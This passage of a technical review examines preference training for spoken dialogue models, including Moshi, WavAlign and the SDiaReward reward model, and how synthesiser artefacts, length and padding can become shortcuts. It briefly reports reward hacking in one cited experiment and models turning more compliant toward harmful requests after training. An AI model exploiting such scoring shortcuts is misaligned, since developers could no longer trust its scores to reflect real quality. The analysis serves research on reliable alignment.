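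2. Mistral Large 2, a text model, read the transcripts and scored Moshi's replies for helpfulness, safety, accuracy, following instructions, tone, interruptions and failure to answer. A program also searched for timing faults, since the text model could not always judge these reliably.
3. Where the content was bad, Mistral revised the reply or wrote a new one. If Moshi had interrupted, the preferred reply came after the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral wrote an answer.
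4. A synthesiser that can place each word at a specified time read out the users' turns with their original timing. It also read the new replies in the voice that Moshi had used, with silence on the user's side.

This produced 283,740 pairs, many of them from overlapping parts of the same conversations. Without the overlaps, there were 154,301. About 57% of these had only a timing fault, 20% only a content fault, and 23% both.

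The source of the rejected audio is less clear. Wu and colleagues say in their method description that they kept Moshi's original audio and synthesised a reply when Mistral had written a new one. But in the caption to their overview diagram, they say that both the user's and the model's turns are synthesised.

| Part of the pair | Who supplied the words | Who supplied the audio |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns | The user | The synthesiser |
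| Rejected reply | Moshi | Moshi or the synthesiser |
| Chosen reply with new content | Mistral | The synthesiser, in Moshi's voice |
| Chosen reply with only the timing changed | Moshi | Not stated |

If the rejected audio is Moshi's own, the two sides have the same voice but come from different sources, so traces of the synthesiser can predict the label. If the synthesiser generated both sides, they match as closely as Slam's pairs do. In the pairs where Moshi had failed to answer, the rejected side is silence, so no choice of synthesiser could make the two sides match.

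### A loss on text tokens

Moshi generates one text token with each frame of its audio. The text token is part of a word or, where there is no word to write, padding that keeps text and sound aligned. Early experiments with both text and audio tokens in the loss were unstable, so Wu and colleagues used only the text tokens. Let $T$ be the text of the reply, $A$ Moshi's audio and $A'$ the user's audio. Training then shifts the log-probability of the text by

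$$\Delta_T(y)=\log\pi_\theta(T\mid x,A,A')-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(T\mid x,A,A')$$

Their main loss divides this shift by the length of each reply:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\Delta_T(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\Delta_T(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)\right]$$

For a six-second reply, only the 75 text tokens count towards the loss, and the 600 audio tokens provide context. Moshi can therefore no longer lower the loss by making a buzz less probable in the audio. A buzz can still have an indirect effect, because Moshi predicts each text token partly from its own earlier audio and could learn to favour certain text after a certain sound.

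The text tokens also encode timing. If those six seconds contain 18 words, most of the 75 tokens are likely to be padding, and the padding determines where the pauses fall. If the synthesiser pauses less than Moshi does and its speech is only on the chosen side, Moshi can learn to pause less even though the loss includes no audio tokens.

Wu and colleagues compared ways of using the two kinds of token. The scores are averages over three tests of factual questions and two of safety.

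| What the training covered | Factual questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi before preference training | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| Preference loss on text | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| Separate preference losses on text and audio | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| One preference loss on text and audio together | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| Preference loss on text, imitation of audio | 34.3 | 78.3 |

Moshi ended up slightly worse than it began on both measures when the preference loss included audio tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because they had improved the content and timing of the chosen replies, but not necessarily the sound. This fits the concern about artefacts. But replacing the preference loss on audio with imitation gave the worst score on factual questions, so the damage can occur without a contrast between chosen and rejected audio. Wu and colleagues scored transcripts of Moshi's spoken answers, so poor pronunciation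 could also explain some of the lost points.

### More talk and better answers

The next comparison varied the preference pairs. The last column gives the number of words Moshi produces before 20 consecutive padding tokens, which amount to 1.6 seconds without a new word.

| Pairs used | Number | Factual questions | Safety | Words before a long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
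| Only the words differ | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Moshi cut the user off | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Moshi failed to answer | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| All pairs without overlaps | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Final selection | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

Pairs that contrasted only the wording, which are the closest to Slam's design, improved factual answers by 0.6 points and made safety worse. Training Moshi only on pairs that contrasted speech with silence produced most of the gain. That set was also more than twice as large as the wording set, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the kind of pair from the effect of the number of pairs.

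Preference pairs that favour speech over silence can teach a model simply to keep talking. Moshi learned to do this, and spoke four times as many words before a long pause. Wu and colleagues call this a "runaway" speech rate, and they included fewer unanswered turns in the final selection partly to limit it. A model that answers more often, or at greater length, also has more chances to give a correct fact.

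Talking more doesn't explain all the gains, though, as a comparison of losses on the final selection shows:

| Loss | Factual questions | Safety | Words before a long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 36.2 | 75.4 | 24.1 |
| DPO divided by length | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 73.1 | 41.9 |
| APO-zero | 39.0 | 77.9 | 54.1 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model. Standard DPO raised safety by 4.5 points and made Moshi talk only slightly more, but it barely improved factual answers. When β was raised from 0.3 to 2.0, the length-divided loss held Moshi to 34.5 words and still gave scores of 38.2 on factual questions and 79.3 on safety, so Moshi had learned something about content as well as learning to talk more.

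For the human evaluation, Wu and colleagues collected four hours of conversation with each version of Moshi. Other people rated the transcripts for coherence, engagement, and relevance and helpfulness. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the aligned version scored higher on all three. In conversations of around 90 and 120 seconds, it still scored higher on engagement, but results on the other two measures were mixed. The training pairs mostly corrected the first bad reply in a conversation, which may be why the benefit was clearest in the short conversations.

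### What happened to Moshi's voice

The raters read transcripts, so they couldn't have noticed a buzz or a flatter voice. Wu and colleagues report only one audio measure from before and after training, the word error rate between the text Moshi generated and Whisper's transcript of its speech. It fell from 5.70% to 4.89%, so pronunciation stayed at least as clear as before. Word error rate is a poor test of naturalness, pitch or background noise.

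Less formal observations suggest that the sound did change. After training only on pairs with different wording, Moshi handled silence less well and occasionally made noises. During silences, the experimenters also noticed noises that their automatic scores missed. These noises appeared even though the main loss contained no audio tokens, so leaving those tokens out does not fully protect the sound. Some training runs performed best about 30% of the way through a pass over the data, another case in which more preference training made a model worse.

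A test with a second voice gives more direct evidence that the audio matters. The experimenters trained another version of Moshi, with a somewhat different female voice, on the pairs made for the first.

| Measure | Original voice, before | Original voice, after | Second voice, before | Second voice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 36.1 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| Safety | 70.9 | 77.8 | 66.2 | 77.2 |
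| Words before a long pause | 20.8 | 51.4 | 19.3 | 91.3 |
| Word error rate | 5.70% | 4.89% | 3.78% | 5.88% |

The second version became safer but much more talkative, and its speech became harder for Whisper to transcribe. Wu and colleagues think the cause may be a mismatch between the model's own voice and the voice in the training audio, which the model uses as context when predicting text. Early experiments suggested that training with a very different voice could fail altogether. The chosen and rejected replies should therefore share a voice that is also close to the model's own.

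Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) did measure predicted sound quality in a later paper on Moshi, *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*. Their method replaces fixed pairs with several replies that the model generates at the same point in a conversation. Training favours those with above-average scores for timing and, in some situations, content. The loss again covers only text tokens. Moshi's average quality score was 2.56 before training and 2.58 or 2.64 afterwards, depending on the data. For PersonaPlex, a model built on Moshi, it went from 2.56 to 2.51 or 2.62. These changes are small, since the scores of individual clips typically varied by about 0.5 to 0.6 around their average.

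This shows that training on text tokens can leave sound quality roughly intact, at least by an automatic score. It doesn't establish how the synthesised pairs affected Moshi in 2025, because here the model learned from its own samples and a penalty kept it close to its starting point.

### What a shared synthesiser leaves unmatched

Even with a shared synthesiser and voice, a longer text makes a longer clip. At 2.5 words a second, ten extra words add 400 Mimi tokens. Pitch and pauses also depend on the wording. A question may end on a rising pitch where a statement falls, and a list has pauses that a short answer lacks. If the preferred replies are usually longer or more often end in a question, the model can respond to those features instead of the content.

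Small edits limit these differences. One example in the instructions Wu and colleagues gave Mistral corrects "There are 17 ounces in a pound" to 16. If one synthesiser read both versions, they would have almost the same length and melody. A refusal to help a burglar can't be worded that similarly to an offer of tips, so safety pairs will usually be less well matched than factual corrections.

Mistral's style is another cue, and it directly affects a loss on text tokens. Mistral was instructed to write short, informal, cheerful replies without filler words. If Moshi says "um" in some rejected replies and Mistral never does in the chosen ones, Moshi can lower its loss by dropping the "um". That may be welcome in an assistant, but it is a change of style that would happen even if every chosen reply were factually wrong. As with SWAG, the chosen and rejected replies have different authors, and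 using the same voice for both doesn't hide this.

The user's speech is synthetic too. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise uses synthetic speech for all the spoken instructions in its preference data, generated with an in-house system. Both replies in a pair follow the same prompt, so the user's synthetic voice can't indicate which reply is preferred. However, the user's tone is lost. If someone said "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, Mistral received only the words and Moshi received a synthesised reading of them, so the pair couldn't train Moshi to detect the distress. Real people did talk to the aligned Moshi in the human evaluation, so the synthetic prompts did not stop it from working with human voices.

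Recorded conversations don't contain the synthesiser's artefacts, but a model can learn other unwanted habits from them. Ohashi and colleagues chose recordings partly to avoid "artificial bias". After training on friendly telephone calls, PersonaPlex began giving short, cooperative answers such as "Yeah" to harmful requests, and its score for handling such requests fell from 3.26 to 3.00. After training on a more varied collection, which included actors improvising, its score was 3.28.

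Lastly, both replies in a pair may be unlike anything the model would say. Neither ending in Slam's pairs came from Slam. Moshi's rejected words were at least its own mistakes, so it had something relevant to unlearn, but most of the better answers came from a much larger text model. Moshi could have assigned those answers low probability because of their style or because of the facts in them, and using the same voice on both sides doesn't separate these causes. Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling both replies from the dialogue model itself.

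## Pairs sampled from the dialogue model itself: Switchboard rewards and WavAlign

When the dialogue model speaks both replies in a pair, no outside synthesiser adds artefacts to just one side, and the rejected reply is one the model really produces. But the replies can differ only in ways the model's samples already do, and differences in delivery tend to be small. In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) had two dialogue models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, answer each of 40 prompts about eight times. People rated the content and the sound of each answer from 1 to 5. Among answers to the same prompt, the variance of the content ratings averaged 1.07 for VITA-Audio and 0.91 for Kimi-Audio, while the variance of the sound ratings averaged only 0.39 and 0.51.

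The developer also has to rank the samples, usually with an automatic judge that makes mistakes. Pairing the best and worst of many samples widens the difference the developer wants, but also any other difference correlated with the score. Suppose the score and loudness are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3. Of two random samples, the higher-scoring one is louder about 60% of the time, while the best of ten is louder than the worst about 75% of the time. By the earlier formula for a one-sided buzz, the best margin for a model that responds only to loudness then rises from 0.4 to 1.1. *Breaking the Quality–Intelligibility Trade-off* tested the choice of score directly, in a system that isolates one speaker from a mixture. In that 2026 experiment, DPO on the same candidates led to either a good result or reward hacking, depending on which measure ranked them.

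### Align-SLM

Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Align-SLM* for models that continue a spoken passage. They sampled several continuations of each audiobook clip, transcribed them with Whisper and scored the transcripts with the text model Mistral 7B. After DPO on high- and low-scoring continuations, listeners' ratings of a 7-billion-parameter model's meaningfulness rose from 3.48 to 3.73, and its predicted audio quality rose from 3.80 to 4.09. Like Slam, the model used HuBERT tokens, so DPO had little acoustic detail to work on. The same audiobooks gave 63,000 usable pairs with this model and 39,000 with a weaker 1.3-billion-parameter one. In a second round with higher thresholds, the counts were 71,000 and 20,000.

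### Separate rewards for Switchboard conversations

Arora and colleagues extended the method to dialogue and built separate pairs for each quality they wanted to improve. Their model transcribes the user's turn, generates a text reply and then converts it to speech. For turns from Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of telephone conversations, the model generated ten text replies and ten spoken versions of each.

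| Quality | Pairs | How they ranked the samples | Text on the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 51,100 | A text model scored coherence and relevance, and a filter caught repetition | Different |
| Audio quality | 32,000 | UTMOS, an automatic predictor of listeners' ratings, picked the highest and lowest | Identical |
| Intelligibility | 61,000 | A speech recogniser's word error rates had to differ by at least 5 percentage points | Identical |
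| Emotion | 21,600 | An emotion encoder compared each version with the human speaker's recorded reply | Identical |

Because the model writes before it speaks, the probability of a spoken reply splits into the probability of its text $s$ and the probability of its audio $a$ given that text. This gives two shifts that can go into the DPO loss:

$$\Delta_{\text{text}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)}\qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{audio}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x,s)}$$

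Arora and colleagues used $\Delta_{\text{text}}$ for the meaning pairs and $\Delta_{\text{audio}}$ for the other three kinds. This stops preferences for better sound from changing the wording, and preferences for better wording from directly penalising any audio token.

The table below gives the results. The second row combines results from four models, each trained on the pairs for one quality and tested on that quality.

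| Training pairs | Meaning (0–10) | Predicted audio quality (1–5) | Word error rate | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| Only those for the quality in the column | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Meaning, audio quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | – |
| All four kinds | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

For the meaning pairs, Arora and colleagues also tried applying DPO to text and speech together, and adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the speech. They found that DPO on text alone gave the strongest and most stable gains, but they report no figures for the alternatives. This finding applies only to the meaning pairs. The audio-quality pairs differ only in their audio tokens, and DPO on those tokens raised predicted quality by 0.9 points.

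The average gain in meaning was small, but the share of replies that scored below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%. Some replies became safer and emptier. When a user began to describe a problem they had when they went into teaching, the trained model answered, "Yeah, I think that's true."

The gains in audio quality call for some caution because Arora and colleagues used UTMOS both to select the audio-quality pairs and to measure the result, and they report no listening test. Their system also synthesises each reply ten times and keeps the version with the fewest recognition errors, so the word error rates are for the best of ten attempts.

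The emotion result is harder to explain. Five systems were ranked by how closely their emotion matched the human recordings. Training on emotion pairs alone improved the model's average rank, but training on all four kinds of pairs left it worse than it had been before. Arora and colleagues suggest that the meaning pairs encouraged generic replies with less feeling.

The sound of the telephone line could be another cause. The emotion encoder compares the model's speech with a telephone recording, and it may respond to the sound of the line as well as to the speaker's feelings. Moshi, one of the five systems, had the highest predicted audio quality, at 3.34, and by far the worst emotion rank, at 4.92. The audio from the model trained on all four kinds of pairs had also become much cleaner, and that model ranked second worst. If this is the cause, an artefact of the recordings influenced which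 clips were chosen, even though no recording appears in any pair. A simple check would be to pass all five systems' speech through the same telephone filter before scoring it.

Arora and colleagues also trained a model that speaks in short blocks while listening. Its meaning score rose only from 5.95 to 6.00. The turn-by-turn model had generated the pairs, so they were not samples of this second model's own speech.

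### One label for many speech tokens

Chen and colleagues studied models that produce text and speech tokens together, and investigated why preference training often makes their speech worse. They start from the mismatch between the single preference label each reply receives and the many speech tokens it contains. They calculated the parameter updates from text tokens and from speech tokens separately. With preference methods, the text tokens contributed most of the update's strength, and the text and speech updates were nearly at right angles on average, though this varied widely from case to case. They conclude that the speech tokens receive weak, noisy updates, which build up and disturb the voice's rhythm and timbre.

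Their measurements fit this account but don't establish it, because the speech updates could also be at right angles to the text updates if they consistently followed an acoustic cue unrelated to the words. Comparing the speech updates from different pairs would help separate the two explanations, since updates driven by noise would point in many directions and those driven by a shared cue mostly in one. The measurements also qualify the earlier worked example, which counted only audio tokens, because a small number of text tokens can outweigh the audio tokens in a model that also writes text.

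To test DPO, Chen and colleagues sampled eight spoken replies to each prompt. A judge gave each one a score for meaning and a score for sound, both from 1 to 5, and they averaged the two:

$$u=\tfrac12\,s_{\text{meaning}}+\tfrac12\,s_{\text{sound}}$$

The reply with the highest average became the chosen reply and the one with the lowest became the rejected reply, if the averages differed by at least 0.5. Ties went to the reply with the higher score for meaning.

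The table compares DPO, reinforcement learning (which scores fresh samples during training), plain imitation of reference answers, and the full WavAlign method. The question scores are based on the models' text, and the style scores on their speech.

| Training | VITA-Audio, questions (%) | VITA-Audio, style (1–5) | Kimi-Audio, questions (%) | Kimi-Audio, style (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 2.55 | 69.1 | 2.56 |
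| Imitation | 50.7 | 2.59 | 64.9 | 2.71 |
| DPO on all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 | 61.8 | 1.70 |
| DPO on text tokens | 54.4 | 2.56 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning on all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 | 69.2 | 2.65 |
| Reinforcement learning on text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 | – | – |
| WavAlign | 57.6 | 2.91 | 70.8 | 2.90 |

DPO on all tokens did severe damage even though both replies came from the same model, so artefacts from an outside synthesiser can't be the cause. DPO also made the written answers worse. Reinforcement learning on all tokens did far less harm and slightly improved Kimi-Audio's style, so including speech tokens in preference training isn't always destructive.

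The way Chen and colleagues combined the scores may partly explain why their results differed from those of Arora and colleagues, who had good results with DPO on audio tokens. A reply with 5 for meaning and 2 for sound averages 3.5, so it beats a reply with 3 for both. DPO on all tokens then raises the probability of the worse-sounding speech relative to the better-sounding speech. This probably happened often, since the samples differed more in content than in sound. Arora and colleagues kept the text identical and scored only the sound, so their label applied to the tokens that DPO changed. The two studies also used different models and training settings, and nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the pairs.

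Even when restricted to text, DPO lowered VITA-Audio's score on a test of harmful requests from 94.1 to 71.3. DPO on all tokens lowered it to 65.0.

### Preferences for text, imitation for speech

In WavAlign, Chen and colleagues let preferences update only the text tokens and used imitation to keep the speech stable. The preference part isn't DPO but group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model gives four spoken replies to a prompt, a judge listens to them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The total loss is

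$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}$$

The imitation term covers both text and speech. The weight $\lambda_t$ changes during training, depending on the four scores $R$. Before smoothing, it is

$$\lambda_t^{\text{raw}}=0.8\;\sigma\big(k\,(R_{\max}-3)\big)\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{4}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the best score and $k$ sets how sharply the weight rises once that score passes 3. Four replies scored 3, 3, 3 and 4 give a weight below 0.04, so the model learns almost entirely by imitation. Scores of 2, 2, 5 and 5 allow a weight of up to 0.45. The smoothed weight combines 90% of its previous value with 10% of the newly computed weight.

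Chen and colleagues then tested variations of the method on VITA-Audio. Without this training, the model scored 51.9 on the same reasoning and instruction tests and 2.55 for style.

| Tokens that preferences update | Weighting | Reasoning and instructions | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Equal | 48.70 | 2.48 |
| Text | Equal | 52.60 | 2.60 |
| Text | 70% imitation, 30% preference | 49.94 | 2.72 |
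| All | Adaptive | 48.84 | 2.50 |
| Text | Adaptive, without smoothing | 53.15 | 2.53 |
| Text | Adaptive, with smoothing | 55.24 | 2.92 |

Restricting preferences to text added 3.9 points for reasoning and 0.12 for style with equal weights, and 6.4 and 0.42 with adaptive weights. But smoothing the weight improved style by 0.39 on its own, so much of WavAlign's advantage in style depends on how it mixes the two kinds of training. More imitation also improved style but worsened reasoning.

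Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge for both the training scores and the style results. As a partial check, listeners found WavAlign's speech more natural than the original model's in 66.2% of comparisons and less natural in 20.0%. They didn't compare it with speech from a model trained by imitation alone, so their ratings don't show whether the preference training helped.

*Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) had already reported trouble with audio tokens, which also caused problems for Moshi. The researchers first applied DPO to every token of a model that alternates between text and audio, but the text and audio then no longer matched properly. They suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to generate speech, so they left the audio tokens out of the DPO loss.

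Leaving audio tokens out of the preference loss keeps a model from learning artefacts through that loss, but it can still learn them by imitation. Many of WavAlign's training questions come from text collections, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so the spoken reference answers were presumably synthetic. A model trained to imitate them would learn the synthesiser's artefacts along with its delivery.

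### A speech module trained separately

A developer can also train timing and speech generation in separate modules. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, built DuplexPO, which listens while it speaks. After ordinary training, they used reinforcement learning to improve only its timing. The model generates four continuations of a short stretch of conversation, and a formula rewards it for starting at the right moment, making brief acknowledgements and stopping when the user interrupts. They then froze everything except the speech generator and trained it by imitation.

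On recorded telephone conversations, the average error in when the model started speaking fell from 0.98 to 0.69 seconds. In a separate test, the model stopped before the user resumed speaking in 100% of cases, up from 64.8%. Its answers to factual and reasoning questions didn't get worse. The evaluation covered timing and transcribed answers, so it doesn't show how the separate speech stage affected the voice.

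Li, Wu and colleagues also tried DPO, pairing the continuations with the highest and lowest rewards. On one collection of recorded conversations, the DPO model yielded its turn properly 77.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the GRPO model. They suggest that DPO loses information by discarding the continuations in between. DPO did slightly better on a few other measures.

The timing rewards don't assess sound, so they don't directly favour any one synthesiser's artefacts. But the system's training data included speech from several synthesisers, and a generator trained to imitate such speech can copy their flaws.

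Preference training can change a model's voice even when the part that produces sound is frozen. Shen and colleagues trained different parts of a speech model on the same 687 preference pairs. When they updated only the backbone, which supplies the input to the sound-producing part, the word error rate fell from 14.3% to 6.0% and similarity to the target speaker rose from 0.466 to 0.508. Updating only the sound-producing part changed little. A developer who wants to keep acoustic preferences out of a model therefore has to consider both what the loss rewards and which module to freeze.

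### What text-only preferences can't teach

Suppose a model writes "I'm sorry" and then speaks it warmly in one version and coldly in another. The text is equally probable in both versions, so the probabilities cancel in a text-only DPO loss, and training on the pair can't make the model prefer the warm version.

VITA-Audio's results show the same limit. DPO on text raised its empathy score from 4.01 to 4.38, but its scores fell from 2.26 to 2.03 for controlling features of the voice and from 1.76 to 1.64 for following style instructions. The model had probably learned kinder wording. Imitation instead raised the score for style instructions to 2.29 and lowered empathy to 3.42. Without preferences on audio, a developer needs good examples of the delivery for the model to imitate, which spoken dialogue data often lacks.

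A text-only loss makes sense for pairs that differ in meaning, since the label concerns the text. For delivery, the results of Arora and colleagues are a reason to keep using audio tokens, with identical text on both sides of each pair and a score that concerns only the sound. The model then depends on the quality of that score. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) accept this dependence in *ParaS2S*, which uses reinforcement learning to improve both content and speaking style from the finished audio. They report that their automatic judge correlates well with human preferences. However, a judge that does so across many replies may still be unable to rank several similar versions of one reply.

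*ParaBridge* (2026) uses the model's own samples without ranking them. The same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher gets an explicit instruction to consider the user's tone and other non-verbal cues. The student generates a reply, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. This resembles the contrast between conditioned and unconditioned speech, but both sets of probabilities apply to the same reply, so there is no second clip with different artefacts. It also gives a training signal at every token instead of one label for the whole reply. The method can teach only behaviour that the instruction already brings out, so it wouldn't help a model that sounds flat even when asked to sound warm.

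## A reward model trained on human against synthetic dialogue: SDiaReward

An automatic judge that ranks a dialogue model's samples can bring the shortcut back if it was trained on pairs with human recordings marked as good and synthetic speech marked as bad. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge in *SDiaReward*, tested whether it had merely learned to detect synthesis, and concluded that it hadn't. Their tests rule out the simplest version of the shortcut but leave several others possible.

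SDiaReward is a reward model that scores a spoken conversation, given the audio and its transcript. Lu and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model for speech and text, in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. SDiaReward averages the network's internal states over the whole conversation and turns the average into a score. An instruction specifies whether to assess the sound or the style of speaking.

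### Two kinds of pair

For the pairs about sound, Lu and colleagues took most of the human conversations from interviews and podcasts on YouTube. The rest were acted scenes from MELD, a collection of television dialogue, and scripted conversations from DailyTalk, a collection of studio recordings. The synthesiser SoulX-Podcast then generated every turn from the same transcripts, in voices cloned from the recordings. The human version was always the chosen side.

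For the style pairs, language models wrote conversations on 250 topics in written English, then rewrote them as casual speech, with sentence fragments and fillers such as "um" and "yeah". One synthesiser read both versions with the same settings, and the casual version was the chosen side.

| Source | Training pairs | Test pairs | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web recordings | 6,879 | 824 | Human speech | Synthesis of the same words |
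| Acted scenes | 309 | 186 | Human speech | Synthesis of the same words |
| Studio recordings | 2,192 | 466 | Human speech | Synthesis of the same words |
| Generated conversations | 2,250 | 250 | Casual wording, synthesised | Written wording, same synthesiser |

The style pairs resemble Slam's, with one synthesiser on both sides, and the human-against-synthetic pairs resemble SpeechAlign's.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also compared the two versions of each human-against-synthetic pair. Lu and colleagues discarded pairs whose last turn scored below 3 out of 5 for content or for coherence with the conversation. They didn't require Gemini to prefer the human version or to find it more natural. The label therefore records which version is human, whether or not a listener would prefer that version.

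### Why the negatives came from a strong synthesiser

A synthesiser that generates each turn separately can change its tone or energy abruptly between turns, and a reward model could identify the rejected side from these jumps alone. Lu and colleagues chose SoulX-Podcast to remove that shortcut, because it generates each turn with the earlier ones as context. Xie, Lin and colleagues (*SoulX-Podcast*, 2025) trained the synthesiser on about 1.3 million hours of speech, including 300,000 hours of conversation, and report that its rhythm and intonation adapt as a dialogue progresses.

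A better synthesiser has fewer obvious flaws, but it can still leave a consistent trace. SoulX-Podcast produced all the rejected speech in these pairs, so any consistent trace it leaves marks the rejected side, as the one-sided buzz does.

The synthetic speech is also about 14% longer than the human speech for the same words, at 110.32 hours against 96.48 after filtering. The reward model receives exactly 30 seconds of each conversation, padded or cut to fit, so a short human conversation can have more padding than its synthetic copy, which would be an easy cue to learn.

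Conversations last 40 seconds on average, so if the cut removes the end, the model often won't receive the last turn. This is another problem, because Lu and colleagues want the model to score how well that turn fits the conversation.

### What the centring term does

Let $r_w$ be the score of the chosen conversation and $r_l$ the score of the rejected one. The training loss, averaged over pairs, is

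$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+0.01\,(r_w+r_l)^2$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which also underlies DPO. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 6 and 4 give the same loss (0.127) as scores of 1 and −1. This term therefore doesn't stop both scores from drifting upwards together. When Lu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with this term alone, the average score of the chosen side rose to about 5.

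The second term centres each pair's scores on zero. It is meant to discourage the model from giving high scores to all clean recordings, which could let a dull studio conversation outscore a lively one from the web. The term adds a penalty of 1.0 for a pair scored 6 and 4, but nothing for a pair scored 1 and −1. With this term, the average chosen score was about 0.32, and accuracy on the human-against-synthetic pairs rose from 95.1% to 96.6%.

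The centring term can't stop the model from relying on a cue that separates the two sides of a pair. If the model gives a score of 1 to every recording with a room hum and −1 to every synthetic version without the hum, the penalty is zero.

Scores also still differed between sources. Chosen web conversations scored around 0.8, while the median for chosen studio conversations was −0.24. Lu and colleagues interpret the gap as sensitivity to expressiveness, since spontaneous talk is livelier than scripted talk. It could also reflect recording conditions, which differ between the two sources.

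### Accuracy on the benchmark

The table gives the share of test pairs that each model ranked correctly, where chance is 50%.

| Model | Web | Acted | Studio | All human-against-synthetic pairs | Style pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDiaReward, 7 billion parameters | 100.0% | 92.5% | 92.3% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| SDiaReward, 3 billion parameters | 99.4% | 55.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.6% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 98.8% |
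| Kimi-Audio | 71.3% | 62.8% | 56.0% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 52.6% | 49.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% | 98.0% |

Gemini and GPT-4o Audio did slightly better than SDiaReward on style, probably because the wording is enough to identify casual speech. On the human-against-synthetic pairs, where the words are the same, GPT-4o Audio was close to chance. The larger SDiaReward model misranked 50 of 1,476 pairs, and none of those 50 came from the web.

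The comparison favours SDiaReward, which had trained on 9,380 pairs from the same sources and synthesiser, while the general models had no such training. Its lead shows that something consistently separates the human dialogue from the synthetic, but not what that is. A fairer comparison would train a simple synthesis detector on the same pairs. If the detector also reached about 97%, SDiaReward's score would be little evidence that it had learned to judge expressiveness.

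Lu and colleagues attribute the smaller model's 55.4% on acted scenes to its size. They suggest that the model relies on prominent features of web and studio recordings and can't handle speech that falls between the two. However, a model of the same size trained without the centring term scored 78.5% on those scenes, so size can't be the whole explanation. Acted scenes also made up only about 3% of the human-against-synthetic training pairs, which may have contributed to the low score.

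When the larger model used only the network's last internal state instead of the average, its accuracy on human-against-synthetic pairs fell from 96.6% to 51.8%. Lu and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread across the conversation. That information could be contextual prosody, but it could also be a synthesis artefact, such as a buzz, that runs through the whole clip. However, accuracy on the easier style pairs also fell, to 40.0%, so this version may have failed to train.

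### What listeners made of the pairs

Lu and colleagues had three people rate each of 75 pairs without knowing which side was which. The table shows how often the raters agreed with the label and the average margin by which SDiaReward scored the chosen side higher.

| Pairs | Number | Average margin | Listeners agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 0.77 | 76.7% |
| Model confident | 20 | 1.65 | 88.3% |
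| Model unsure | 20 | 0.06 | 78.3% |
| Model wrong | 15 | −0.19 | 93.3% |

Listeners agreed with the labels 83.5% of the time overall, but pairs that the model got wrong made up a fifth of this sample, compared with about 3% of the benchmark. The random pairs therefore give a better estimate of agreement.

SDiaReward therefore matches the labels more often than listeners do. It may have learned to recognise the source of the audio even where people don't prefer the human version. The gap could also come from careless ratings, which a model can average out during training, or from sampling error, since the standard error for the random pairs is 9.5 percentage points.

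Listeners agreed with the label on almost all the pairs that the model got wrong, so whatever made the human version better was obvious to people but didn't decide the model's score. Lu and colleagues note that the remaining disagreements often came from the acted scenes, where the transcripts don't always match the audio and some clips cut speech off. Such a mismatch is another possible cue, since the synthesiser reads the transcript exactly and the human recording may differ from it.

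### Three unseen synthesisers

To test for shortcuts, Lu and colleagues replaced SoulX-Podcast with three synthesisers whose speech was not in SDiaReward's training data. They ran the same test on a fake-speech detector, which they used as a stand-in for a model that relies on artefacts.

| Synthesiser | Detector's accuracy | SDiaReward 3B's accuracy | SDiaReward 7B's accuracy | SDiaReward 7B's average score for the synthetic side |
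|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TTS | 89.9% | 93.0% | 98.3% | −0.62 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 38.6% | 93.1% | 95.3% | −0.04 |
| FireRedTTS-2 | 94.5% | 72.7% | 90.9% | 0.29 |

The paper's text gives CosyVoice 2 an average score of −0.09, but its results table gives −0.04. The synthesisers rank in the same order with either figure.

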